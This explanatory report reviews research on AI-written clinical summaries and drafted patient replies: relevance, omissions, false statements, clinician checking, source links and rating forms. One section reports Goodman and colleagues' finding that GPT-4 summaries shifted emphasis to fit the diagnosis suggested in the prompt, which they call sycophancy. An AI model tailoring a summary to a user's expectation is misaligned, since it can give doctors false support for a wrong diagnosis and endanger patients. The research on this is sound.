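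GPT-4o's labels matched the trainees' 47.7 percent of the time. For three other models, software estimated which sentences most influenced each model's answer, and agreement ranged from 44.9 to 65.9 percent. The two methods differ too much to rank the models fairly, and a sentence can be relevant without having much influence on the answer. All four models are now old, but their mistakes are still informative. They tended to give weight to extreme laboratory values that were irrelevant to the question and to miss subtler clues.

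The trainees also disagreed with one another, so Hao and colleagues averaged their labels. If one trainee considered a sentence highly relevant and two considered it irrelevant, it counted as irrelevant. This works for an exam, but with a patient summary, the outvoted trainee might be the only one who noticed a dangerous drug interaction.

Removing the sentences that trainees had labelled less relevant helped both trainees and most of the models. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA* rose from 68.5 to 78.7 percent. Some of this gain may have come from hints, because the researchers used labels only from trainees who had answered correctly, and those trainees may have kept the sentences that pointed to the right answer. But GPT-4o's accuracy on the same cases rose by about as much when it chose which sentences to remove, so removing distracting detail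 probably explains part of the gain.

Some of the discarded sentences were useful. After the sentences were removed, GPT-4o gave wrong answers to between 2.1 and 6.5 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, depending on the question set.

A physician who reviewed the labels found that the less relevant text often described medications, allergies, travel, smoking or normal findings. These details may not help a student name a disease, but a doctor prescribing an antibiotic needs to know about allergies. Labels made for one question can therefore be wrong for another question about the same patient.

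More recent results are encouraging. In *ASCRIBE*, a model's grades of clinical significance agreed well with a physician's (kappa 0.743). Each grade had a written definition based on patient care, but the test involved only one physician and 23 consultations.

Disagreement between doctors may also matter less than it seems. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), pairs of clinicians reviewed answers to questions about patients' charts. The researchers examined 50 cases in which the pair disagreed and found that most reflected how much detail each clinician preferred. They thought these differences were unlikely to affect what a doctor did next. OmitEHR's two reviewers also disagreed about importance, but the Living Benchmark used specific questions, which make it easier to decide what belongs in an answer.

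### Drafted messages at Dartmouth

Replying to patients' messages is a different task from writing summaries, but researchers have measured unwanted content more precisely in replies. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians wrote to the same messages. In this study, precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains.

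Three small models with no special training averaged a precision of 0.07 and a recall of 0.26 on one set of messages. Clinicians would have had to delete 93 percent of such a draft and add most of what they wanted to write to turn it into their own reply. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43 on another set, with a prompt that described the usual elements of a good reply.

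Much of the excess was medical explanation and advice. Across all the messages, 89 percent of the small models' drafts included a medical assessment and 82 percent included a treatment plan, compared with 34 and 19 percent of clinicians' replies. Only 2 percent of the drafts included questions about symptoms, compared with 36 percent of clinicians' replies. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that models give so much advice because their general training rewards helpfulness and safety.

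Training the small models on 144,000 past conversations doubled their precision to 0.15 but reduced their recall to 0.16. The trained models included less text that clinicians would delete, but they also left out more of what clinicians wanted.

These scores are low partly because clinicians write different replies to the same message. Three clinicians each answered the same 40 messages, and using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would have reduced the editing by only 24 percent, compared with 26 percent for the best AI drafts. Clinicians would probably delete less than the scores imply, since they can send an acceptable reply that they wouldn't have written themselves.

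Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the university's news report on the study, says that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. The researchers have not yet timed clinicians, so this is a prediction. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, thinks a draft may slow the doctor down if 75 percent of it has to be changed. He guesses that the benefit is substantial when the doctor edits less than 30 percent.

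This concern applies most directly to hospital course summaries, which a doctor edits and signs. Nobody has to edit a chart summary before reading it, so the main drawback of extra detail there is the added reading time.

### One-line summaries for emergency physicians

Relevance is easier to judge when the model knows why the patient has come. Emergency physicians usually open a note with a "one-liner", a sentence that gives the patient's age, important history and current complaint. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had GPT-4o write one-liners for 99 emergency visits and compared them with the treating doctors' own.

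GPT-4o received the patient's complaint and chose which notes to read from the most recent hospital admission. It used about half of the available notes, and its choices mostly made sense. For example, it requested heart tracings for all eight patients with shortness of breath and for none of the four with back pain. It then wrote one sentence, using three doctors' one-liners from similar cases as examples.

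Twenty-one emergency physicians compared the two sentences for each visit without knowing who had written which, with one reviewer per visit. They preferred GPT-4o's in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, and rated the other 11 as ties. That difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o had a clearer lead in the ratings, which were out of five:

| | GPT-4o | Treating doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.18 | 3.40 |
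| Completeness | 3.69 | 3.25 |
| Usefulness for decisions | 3.88 | 3.21 |

The comparison favours GPT-4o because reviewers checked both sentences against the same earlier notes. The treating doctors had also examined and talked to the patients, so reviewers could mistake something a patient had just told a doctor for an invention.

The reviewers' comments are more useful here than the scores because they show what made a fact relevant. One reviewer preferred a doctor's sentence because it mentioned drug-resistant bacteria in the urine of a patient with abdominal pain. Another preferred GPT-4o's sentence because the doctor had left out a heart rhythm problem that might have made the patient dizzy and caused a fall. Reviewers also valued facts that affected what they would do next, such as unstable vital signs or which specialists to call.

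Dates mattered too, because a recent hospital stay can change how a doctor approaches a complaint. One reviewer objected to not knowing how recent a patient's problems were. In early trials without example cases, GPT-4o sometimes presented a long-standing condition as a new complaint.

GPT-4o's sentences tended to be less complete when the progress notes were longer. The correlation was weak, but it fits the idea that repetition in the notes makes important facts harder to find.

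### Outpatient and inpatient summaries at Hartford

Hartford, a health system that uses Epic, tried chart summaries in its clinics and hospital wards. CT Lin (2026) relays Hartford's experience in *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments*, a set of notes from Epic's users' meeting. Lin is a physician who ran clinical software for many years at UCHealth, a Colorado health system.

The inpatient teams were delighted because the draft hospital course was exactly what they wanted. Use fell quickly in the clinics, where doctors thought the summaries were "not wrong" but incomplete and less relevant.

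A long summary can still omit an important finding. One outpatient summary described a patient's weight loss but did not mention a lung mass, because the tool used mainly notes and had no access to the radiology study. The mass might have explained the weight loss, and the doctor considered the summary misleading. Another summary went through a patient's 21 problems one by one, using six paragraphs to cover only some of them.

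Hartford shelved the outpatient tool and plans to reconsider it later. Lin says Epic is planning major improvements to outpatient summaries as a result.

The two settings may differ because a hospital stay has a beginning, an end and usually a main problem, so most of the patient's history falls outside the summary's scope. An outpatient visit may concern any of 21 problems, and the AI has to predict which. Missing radiology data may also have contributed, and Lin gives no usage figures, so Hartford's experience does not show how much each factor mattered.

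### When true statements mislead

A summary can mislead a doctor even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a summary for a patient with chest pain might begin with his high cholesterol and his father's heart attack, and not mention his swollen calf and recent long flight until the last paragraph. The calf and the flight suggest a blood clot in the lung, but a doctor who reads only the beginning may look for a heart attack first.

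Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan warned about misleading emphasis in a *JAMA* opinion article in January 2024. They argued that a record can be summarised accurately in many ways, and that no single choice of what to include, or in what order, is correct. Differences in length, organisation and tone could "nudge clinician interpretations", as Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) quotes them. Psychologists and doctors know that how information is framed can change medical decisions.

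EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes how Goodman tested ChatGPT, running GPT-4, on a small sample of real, de-identified clinical documents. Repeating the same prompt on the same discharge document produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the history. Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also differed in clinically important ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or pneumonia.

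Goodman and colleagues attribute that second result to sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to expect. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could get a summary that makes pneumonia look more likely, then mistake the summary for independent support.

But doctors want some of this behaviour. The UCSF one-liners were useful partly because GPT-4o was given the patient's complaint and selected details relevant to it. Unlike a complaint such as chest pain, the prompt "possible heart attack" already suggests a diagnosis. A summary written for that prompt can reasonably put the heart history first, but it becomes dangerous if it omits the swollen calf.

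A small factual error can have the same effect as misleading emphasis. In one of Goodman's tests, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the summary added "fever", completing the typical set of pneumonia symptoms. Checking each claim separately could catch this error, but not true facts presented in a misleading order.

According to the University of Maryland School of Medicine, where Goodman and Morgan work, the article found no comprehensive standards beyond the general view that summaries should be "consistently accurate and concise". The chest pain summary above could meet both criteria. Goodman and colleagues wanted standards that also test for sycophancy. They also wanted clinical studies of how different summaries affect patient care.

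Later evidence supports parts of their argument. Epic's inpatient tool also gave inconsistent summaries when Mount Sinai regenerated them, so the variation that Goodman saw in a few documents also occurs in a working product. TechTarget reports that in the Stanford pilot of AI-drafted hospital course summaries, physicians' complaints about omissions included details that the summary mentioned but did not emphasize enough. They also complained that some summaries did not fully convey doctors' uncertainty or the competing diagnoses. The physicians judged that 88 percent of the unedited summaries had no potential for harm, but reviewing the text cannot show whether a different emphasis would have led another doctor to a different treatment.

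## What clinicians catch and miss when they check a summary

Hospitals rely on clinicians to find the mistakes in AI-written summaries. Doctors edit and sign hospital course summaries, but the reader of a chart summary decides how much of it, if any, to check. In a survey at Mount Sinai, 45.9 percent of respondents were comfortable relying on the output with little checking.

### Ways to check a summary

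The quickest check is to compare the summary with what the clinician remembers about the patient. A doctor who has looked after someone for a week will notice if the summary mentions an operation that never happened. Doctors can also catch errors in the record itself this way. Yazdany knew that her patient had stopped tacrolimus, although the note said to continue it. But few doctors remember every potassium result, and a doctor who took over the ward yesterday will remember very little about its patients.

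Another option is to spot-check the items where a mistake would do most harm, such as medications, allergies, test results and plans. It helps to compare in both directions. For example, checking each allergy in the summary against the allergy list will expose any that were invented, and then checking the list against the summary will expose any that are missing.

Checking the plan should catch many of the false statements that Kornblith found in summaries of emergency visits. But a clinician who checks only medications, allergies, results and plans would miss most of the omissions, which were mainly in the physical examination and the history of the patient's complaint. A third of GPT-4's summaries in that study had no errors, so clinicians will often find nothing when they check, and some may stop checking.

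Some tools link each statement in a summary to the note it came from. This saves the reader from searching for the passage, but it doesn't help them find information the summary left out.

Reading the whole record is the most thorough method. It can reveal all three kinds of failure, but it takes up the time the summary was supposed to save. At 240 words a minute, the median emergency chart that Patterson and colleagues measured in 2022 would take about four hours to read.

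| Way of checking | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the patient | False statements, memorable omissions, some errors in the record | Exact values, anything the clinician never knew |
| Spot checks | False statements and omissions among the items checked | Everything else |
| Source links | Statements that the linked note does not support | Omissions, errors in the note, newer notes that contradict it |
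| Full rereading | All three kinds of failure | Errors in the record that nothing else in it contradicts |

A clinician who has never met the patient cannot check a summary against memory. Most readers of chart summaries are in this position, since a doctor who already knows the patient has less need of one. If a summary wrongly states that an elderly man lives with his wife, his family doctor may remember that she died last year, but an emergency physician has no reason to doubt the summary. Omissions are even harder for a stranger to notice. The physician can ask the patient, but only if he is well enough to answer and remembers his history.

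Clinicians miss many omissions even when they have the source text. In the small test of CARE, clinicians working without the software found only about half of the omissions.

### A trial in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) gives the main results of a trial, released on medRxiv in October 2026, that measured what doctors corrected in real discharge documents. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. For one group, doctors put together the discharge document from standard templates. For the other, an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a clinician could edit before signing. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI-assisted documents.

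Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82 percent) but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27 percent). With only 22 errors of each kind, the 95 percent intervals are wide, about 61 to 93 percent and 13 to 48 percent, but they do not overlap. The gap could still be misleading if many of the errors came from one doctor, or from one abbreviation that the model kept getting wrong.

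The abbreviations may have been harder to catch because a wrong expansion often looks right. For example, some doctors write "NAD" for "no acute distress", which describes how a child looks, and others for "no abnormality detected", which describes an examination result. Either phrase reads naturally in a discharge document. A doctor has reason to question an unfamiliar statement about a fever, but to catch a wrongly expanded "NAD" they would have to go back to the original note and work out what its author meant.

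The final documents still contained four of the unsupported additions and 16 of the wrong expansions, or about one known error for every three AI-assisted documents. Doctors had edited most of those documents, so an edit is poor evidence that someone checked the rest of the text.

No discrepancy in the 117 final records was rated seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but 58 AI-assisted documents are too few to rule out rare harm. Even if 5 percent of such documents had a serious error, a sample of 58 would contain none about one time in 20. The analysis also left out almost a quarter of the randomised children. The AI drafts made no difference to the trial's main outcome, which was how well families understood the visit.

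These doctors were probably in a good position to check, because the document described one short visit to their own department. A doctor reading a summary of ten years of strangers' notes would find it harder to tell what an abbreviation meant.

### NYU Langone's test of edited drafts

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) covers reviews of longer documents by doctors who did not know the patients. The study used 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023 at NYU Langone Health in New York, each lasting four to eight days. Every admission had two hospital course summaries, one from the patient's record and one from a tool built into Epic's EHR.

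Ten resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) edited both kinds without being told which was which. For each patient, they had ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to improve each summary. They aimed to make it complete, concise, cohesive and free of "confabulations", the study's word for false or made-up statements. Eight senior hospital doctors then compared the edited pairs, also without being told who had written the originals. Two of them judged each pair, giving 200 ratings.

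The main measure was the share of the text that the residents changed:

Share edited = single-character changes ÷ characters in the longer version

The residents' character changes, divided by the length of the longer version (original or edited), averaged 31.5 percent for the AI drafts and 44.8 percent for the physicians' summaries. Part of this gap comes from the AI drafts being longer, at an average of 282 words against 226, which increases the denominator. The residents made an average of 617 character changes to the AI drafts and 782 to the physicians' summaries, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate measure of how much the meaning changed was also lower for the AI drafts, at 2.4 percent against 4.9 percent.

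Senior doctors judged that the edited AI drafts were more complete than the physicians' summaries but contained more false statements (confabulations). The physician's summary was freer of confabulations in 52 of the 200 ratings, the AI-drafted one was freer in 19, and the two tied in 129. The physician's advantage was slight in 43 of the 52 ratings and clear in only 9. Conciseness, cohesion and the overall score did not differ clearly.

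The pilot does not show how many errors the residents caught, because nobody counted the false statements in the unedited drafts. The senior doctors compared summaries instead of checking each claim, and nobody assessed whether the errors could have harmed anyone.

In group discussions, the senior doctors attributed many of the false statements to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The order is difficult to check in three minutes because the editor has to find the date of each event separately. The tool's models had small context windows, so it summarised each note, merged those summaries by day, and then summarised the differences between one day and the next. Small and colleagues write that this workaround often scrambled the order of events, and that newer models don't need it. A current tool would probably make fewer of these errors.

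In an invited commentary, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) agree that a time limit makes the test realistic, but note that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have been too little for the residents to detect subtle errors. A resident who had treated the patient all week would probably do better. This objection does not apply to chart summaries, because their readers, like the NYU residents, often don't know the patient and have ten minutes or less to look at the record.

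### Planted errors in messages to patients

Planting known errors in drafts lets researchers count the ones doctors miss, which was not possible in the NYU pilot. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with replies to patients' messages, a different task from checking a summary but one that also requires a doctor to find mistakes in a fluent draft. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 simulated messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians corrected the errors before "sending" the replies.

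All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors. Some of the errors had serious safety implications.

That result may be less bad than it sounds, because it counts every physician who missed even one of the four errors. If physicians caught each error 47 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about one in 20 would catch all four. The result is therefore consistent with physicians catching nearly half of the errors, but also with them catching far fewer.

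The physicians knew that no real patient would receive their replies, so they may have taken less care than usual. But doctors can recognise some bad medical advice from general knowledge. An incorrect date or dose in a patient summary may be medically plausible, in which case they can catch it only by checking the record.

### When editing makes a draft less complete

Doctors can also remove correct information when they edit. Song, Park and colleagues tested this at a large hospital in Seoul in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated EHR. After an hour's break, they received the same cases in a different order and edited drafts written by a small model based on Meta's Llama 3. Three other emergency physicians scored all the versions out of five without knowing how each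 had been produced.

| | Written by hand | Unedited AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. A doctor who shortens a note will sometimes cut a fact that another doctor wanted, which would explain the loss of completeness. The NYU residents also cut more than they added, removing an average of 396 characters from each AI draft and adding 197. Unnecessary detail is easier to correct than errors or omissions because editors can see it on the page.

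The falls in completeness and correctness are small and open to doubt. Each evaluator saw the same AI draft six times, once alongside each physician's notes, and may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, conciseness was the one clear difference between the edited and unedited drafts. The evaluators also agreed less about correctness than about any other quality. The study is therefore weak evidence that editing does harm, and no evidence that it made the drafts more accurate.

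An audit of the 50 drafts found one made-up statement, which described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to judge how much experience matters, but invented treatment seems fairly easy to notice, as it was in the paediatric trial.

The audit also found omissions in six drafts. Song and colleagues looked for the missing items in the physicians' handwritten notes for those cases, and 21 of the 36 notes lacked them too. They conclude that the items were probably unimportant. The physicians may instead have tended to overlook the same things as the model, which had learned from 592 earlier cases at the same hospital. If so, the doctors best placed to review the drafts would be unlikely to notice the gaps. The other 15 notes included the missing item, so some physicians had thought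 it worth recording. Song and colleagues do not report whether those physicians put it back when they edited the draft.

### How much of this is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and check it less carefully for mistakes. William Small, who led the NYU pilot, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* that clinicians need to know that AI output can be convincing, and that busy people are especially prone to the bias.

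The pilot is weak evidence for automation bias, because the residents were not told which summaries came from the AI and so had little reason to trust those more. Some may have guessed, since the AI drafts were all roughly the same length while the physicians' summaries varied widely. The AI drafts may also have started with more errors, so that more remained after three minutes of editing. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one possible explanation, along with the prompt, the way the tool processed the notes, and the design of the study.

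The Seoul study shows that drafts influence what doctors write. The physicians' edited notes shared more wording with the AI drafts (0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the notes they had written by hand for the same patients (0.69), and this was true of five of the six physicians. But doctors have no reason to reword a good draft, and the physicians cut their median writing time from 69.5 seconds to 32 by leaving most of it alone. The overlap would be a concern only if they had left in mistakes that they would have avoided without the draft.

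Doctors in the paediatric trial also removed most of the unsupported additions. They probably read the drafts with some care but had no reason to question an expansion that made sense. If they had stopped paying attention, they should have missed the additions about as often as the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

Researchers could test for automation bias by giving clinicians the same faulty summary and telling half of them that a colleague wrote it. The result would affect what hospitals should do. Warnings about trusting AI might help if clinicians are too trusting, but a doctor who has three minutes to check a week of events needs more time or a faster way to check instead.

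Subramanian and Rosner also warn that after months of use, clinicians could become complacent, lose skills, or start to copy the AI's errors and biases. None of the studies above lasted long enough to test this. A doctor who has read 500 sound summaries may check the next one less carefully than a volunteer who knows researchers are watching.

### Do source links help?

After the pilot, NYU Langone worked with Epic to link every fact in the AI drafts to a clinical note. Subramanian and Rosner welcome the change because it should let busy clinicians find and verify statements more easily. NYU has not reported whether clinicians caught more errors once the links were added.

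The best evidence comes from Duke University's health system, which built a tool called Scout. It searches a patient's record, writes an answer or summary, and attaches a source to each claim. If the source is a note, an "evidence card" shows the relevant passage. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested it with 20 clinicians and other clinical staff in seven specialties. Each participant completed ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a patient's case for a meeting of cancer specialists. They used Scout for five tasks and only the EHR for the other five, in random order. When using Scout, they had to check their work using its source links or the EHR.

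The study excluded anyone who already knew the patients, so it tested only how people check summaries of patients unfamiliar to them. The tasks took an average of 9.67 minutes with the EHR alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout, a reduction of 37.6 percent. The Scout times include writing the request and waiting for the answer.

A senior physician who knew the patients then scored each finished task from 0 to 10, without knowing whether the participant had used Scout. Gao and colleagues decided in advance that Scout would count as "non-inferior" if the 95 percent interval ruled out a loss of half a point or more.

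| | Scout minus EHR alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to +0.61 |
| Completeness | +0.84 | +0.44 to +1.24 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to +0.43 |

Scout passed on all three measures, and tasks done with it were more complete. Checking a linked answer can therefore be faster than searching the record without making the result noticeably worse. But the trial had no version of Scout without links, so it cannot show what the links contributed, if anything. Most of the time saved probably came from Scout doing the search.

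When participants used Scout, they rated their own performance about five points worse on a scale from 0 to 100, although the senior physicians scored the work at least as highly as work done without it. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of facts they have found themselves. The participants' lower confidence is roughly the opposite of what automation bias would predict, though most of them were new to the tool and knew they were in a trial.

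Links can also help people catch an automated checker's mistakes. Gao and colleagues had an LLM judge, adapted from VeriFact, examine Scout's output, and then reviewed all 187 claims for five patients by hand. The judge approved 170 claims, all correctly. It flagged the other 17, but the record supported 11 of them. In several cases the judge had missed evidence that Scout correctly cited, so a person who opened the link could have quickly dismissed the false alarm.

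Seventeen flags are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, but they are a reason for caution about other automated counts. Stanford's estimate of 2.33 unsupported claims per ChatEHR summary also comes from a judge adapted from VeriFact. If the same share of its flags were false alarms as at Duke, the true figure would be about 0.8. Stanford used a different model as the judge and split the text differently, so its false-alarm rate could be higher or lower.

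### What links cannot show

A statement in a summary can be out of date even when its link leads to a note that supports it. In Duke's manual review, one of the two main kinds of real error was Scout's use of old information that newer documents contradicted. Suppose a summary says that a patient uses oxygen at home and links to a January note that confirms it, but a March note records that she no longer needs oxygen. A doctor who follows the link will become more confident in a false statement. To catch the error, the doctor would have to check the note's date and then search for anything newer.

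Two of the six claims that Duke's reviewers counted as unsupported were true, but Scout had not cited the right source for them. Readers may delete a true claim if they can't find its source.

The most important limit is that a summary has no links to the information it leaves out. If it omits a lung nodule, a doctor can open every link, find every statement correct, and still not learn about the nodule. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Scout's omissions need further study. Their participants' work was more complete with Scout, but this was because of what Scout found, and doesn't mean that the links exposed what it had missed.

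Links also take time to use. The summaries in Mount Sinai's evaluation averaged about 60 claims each. At ten seconds per link, a doctor would need ten minutes to check them all, longer than the average Duke participant took to finish a whole task with Scout. Doctors will open a few links, so links mainly make spot checks faster. A page full of links may also look so well supported that readers open none of them.

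### What doctors miss without AI

Doctors also miss things when they read a record themselves. In the Duke trial, participants who searched the EHR on their own produced less complete work than those who used Scout. In Seoul, the handwritten notes scored lower than the edited AI drafts on every measure.

Doctors also find fault with summaries written by other clinicians. Imperial College London describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays in which 12 doctors reviewed either an AI-written discharge summary or the clinician's original for each stay, without knowing which it was. They approved 92 percent of the AI-written summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70 percent of the clinicians'. However, approval is a weaker test than checking each claim against the record. The NYU pilot shows that an AI-drafted summary can be more complete and still contain more false statements.

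The reply is most convincing for chart summaries, because without an imperfect summary, a busy emergency physician would realistically just sample the record quickly. The Duke results suggest that using a linked summary and doing some checking is at least as good as that quick sample.

A doctor who reads a summary cannot see which notes it omits, whereas one who samples the record knows which notes they skipped and can return to the cardiology letters if the patient mentions a heart problem. A false statement in a summary can also lead the doctor to act on something that never happened, while missing a note leaves them unaware of a fact.

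The reply is weaker for hospital course summaries, because the doctor who signs one has often treated the patient and knows things that are not in the notes. If that doctor misses a wrong abbreviation, it will reach the family doctor and any AI tool that later summarises the chart.

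## Rating summaries and comparing them with doctors' own

Whether an AI-written summary is good enough depends partly on what a doctor would have written instead. Researchers usually test this by asking other doctors to score both versions without knowing who wrote which. In four such comparisons, the AI summaries ranged from clearly better than the doctors' to slightly worse. The models in all four are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers judge newer tools by the same methods.

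### How a blinded rating study works

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a UCSF study, illustrates the usual steps. The researchers randomly sampled 100 general medicine stays from 2019 to 2022. Random sampling stops researchers from picking easy patients, but entry rules can still exclude harder cases. In this study, a stay had to last three to six days with no transfer between specialties, and its notes had to fit in the model's context window. Only about 4 percent of the 145,501 stays on file qualified, and the results may not hold for a patient who spent six weeks in hospital, including four in intensive care.

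GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, wrote the narrative part of each discharge summary from the notes. Fourteen hospital doctors then looked for inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations in both the AI's version and the original doctor's, with two reviewers checking each stay independently. They compared each version with the full notes instead of treating the doctor's summary as correct, so they could find the doctor's mistakes too. This is difficult, and eight of the reviewers needed retraining after practising on two cases.

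Eight other physicians, from primary care and nursing facilities, joined them in scoring overall quality, comprehensiveness, concision and coherence from 1 to 5. Such physicians are the usual readers of discharge summaries, and they may want different things in a summary than the doctors who write it.

The writing style of a summary can reveal whether AI or a clinician wrote it, even when raters aren't told. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, the British study of simulated primary care records, raters correctly identified the author about 90 percent of the time. Their scores could therefore have reflected distrust of AI or enthusiasm for it, which hiding the author's identity is meant to prevent.

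### Scoring harm

A simple count of errors treats a wrong date of discharge like a wrong dose of insulin, so some studies also score potential harm. UCSF's hospital study and its emergency study, by Kornblith and colleagues, both used a scale adapted from one for reporting actual harm to patients:

| Score | Potential for |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harm |
| 1 | Distress or inconvenience |
| 2 | Additional treatment |
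| 3 | Temporary harm |
| 4 | Permanent harm |
| 5 | Lifelong injury or disfigurement |
| 6 | Severe permanent harm |
| 7 | Death |

Averages on this scale can mislead because one death counts the same as seven minor inconveniences, and many trivial errors can obscure a few grave ones. The emergency study's average of 0.57 includes an error that scored 6, in which GPT-4 wrote that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. A single senior physician assigned all the scores, and another might have been stricter.

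Hallucinations had the lowest average in that study, at 0.42, compared with 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies. Many of the hallucinations were routine advice that nobody had recorded, such as when to return to the emergency department, which may explain the low score.

### Agreement between raters

Doctors who read the same summary often score it differently. In the NYU Langone pilot, Small and colleagues found that senior doctors gave the same rating only 26 to 47 percent of the time, depending on which quality they were judging, and were within one point of each other 63 to 88 percent of the time. Physicians' agreement was also low in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, a Swiss study of notes in German.

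Raters can also agree on a total score for different reasons. Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, report high agreement on the global score and lower agreement on individual items. One doctor may deduct a point for a missing allergy and another for a rambling paragraph. To improve its tool, a hospital needs to know which problem led to the deduction.

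### PDSQI-9, a rating form for AI-written summaries

The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9) is one of the few formally tested forms for rating AI-written summaries of several notes. A team from the University of Wisconsin, Epic and other institutions presented it in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025). The older form they adapted was for notes written by doctors and did not cover hallucinations and other problems typical of LLMs. A panel of nine, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, revised the items over three rounds.

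Raters score eight items from 1 to 5 and answer yes or no to the ninth, on stigmatizing language. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect.

| Item | A good summary | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Has appropriate citations | 0.77 |
| Succinct | Is brief and does not repeat itself | 0.66 |
| Thorough | Covers every pertinent issue | 0.42 |
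| Organized | Helps the reader follow the clinical course | 0.40 |
| Accurate | Contains no incorrect information | 0.39 |
| Useful | Is relevant and informative | 0.35 |
| Synthesized | Reflects an understanding of the patient's condition | 0.31 |
| Comprehensible | Is clear and unambiguous | 0.15 |
| Stigmatizing | Has no stigmatizing language | Not calculated |

"Accurate" covers unsupported claims, "Thorough" covers omissions, and "Succinct" and "Useful" cover unnecessary detail. Raters agreed most on citations and brevity, which they can judge largely from the summary itself. They agreed much less on accuracy and thoroughness, which require searching the notes. Agreement on "Accurate" and "Comprehensible" was low partly because nearly every summary got a 4 or 5, so small disagreements account for most of the variation in scores.

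To test the form, the team had LLMs summarise three to five earlier notes for each of 200 patients. GPT-4o wrote 100 of the summaries, and two weaker models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, wrote 50 each. The researchers wanted a wide range of quality, so in some prompts they told the models to introduce hallucinations or leave things out. Seven trained physicians completed 779 evaluations, which typically took 10 to 11 minutes each, including reading the notes.

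The headline result is an intraclass correlation of 0.867, which is high, while alpha for the whole form is only 0.575. The two figures differ because this version of the intraclass correlation measures the reliability of several raters' average score. Averaging cancels out some of the raters' individual quirks:

Reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one rater. With five raters, an average reliability of 0.867 corresponds to an r of about 0.57, almost the same as alpha. A hospital that asks one doctor to score each summary should therefore expect a reliability of about 0.57. With two doctors, it would rise to about 0.73, and with three, to about 0.80.

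Even these figures may overstate how well raters would agree on a working tool's summaries. It is easier to agree that a sabotaged summary is worse than a good one than to rank two decent summaries. The notes were also short, with a median of 2,971 words per patient, about a twentieth of the length of the median emergency chart in 2022. Longer notes led to lower thoroughness scores and more disagreement about them, so summaries of full charts would probably be harder to rate.

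### Can an LLM judge fill in the form?

Ten minutes per summary is too slow for routine use. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) therefore gave LLM judges the form and the same notes, summaries and instructions the physicians had received. They ran each judge seven times on 40 summaries set aside for testing, then compared its median scores with the physicians' medians.

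OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with an intraclass correlation of 0.818 and an alpha of 0.677. It took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per summary. Its alpha was higher than the 0.575 among the physicians, but this doesn't mean it is more reliable than a physician, because its alpha is based on median scores, which smooth out individual differences on both sides, while the 0.575 compares individual physicians' scores.

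The typical difference between o3-mini's scores and the physicians' was zero, but in at least a quarter of cases the scores differed by a point or more in the same direction. A hospital that reviews every summary scoring below 4 would have to adjust that cut-off if o3-mini did the scoring.

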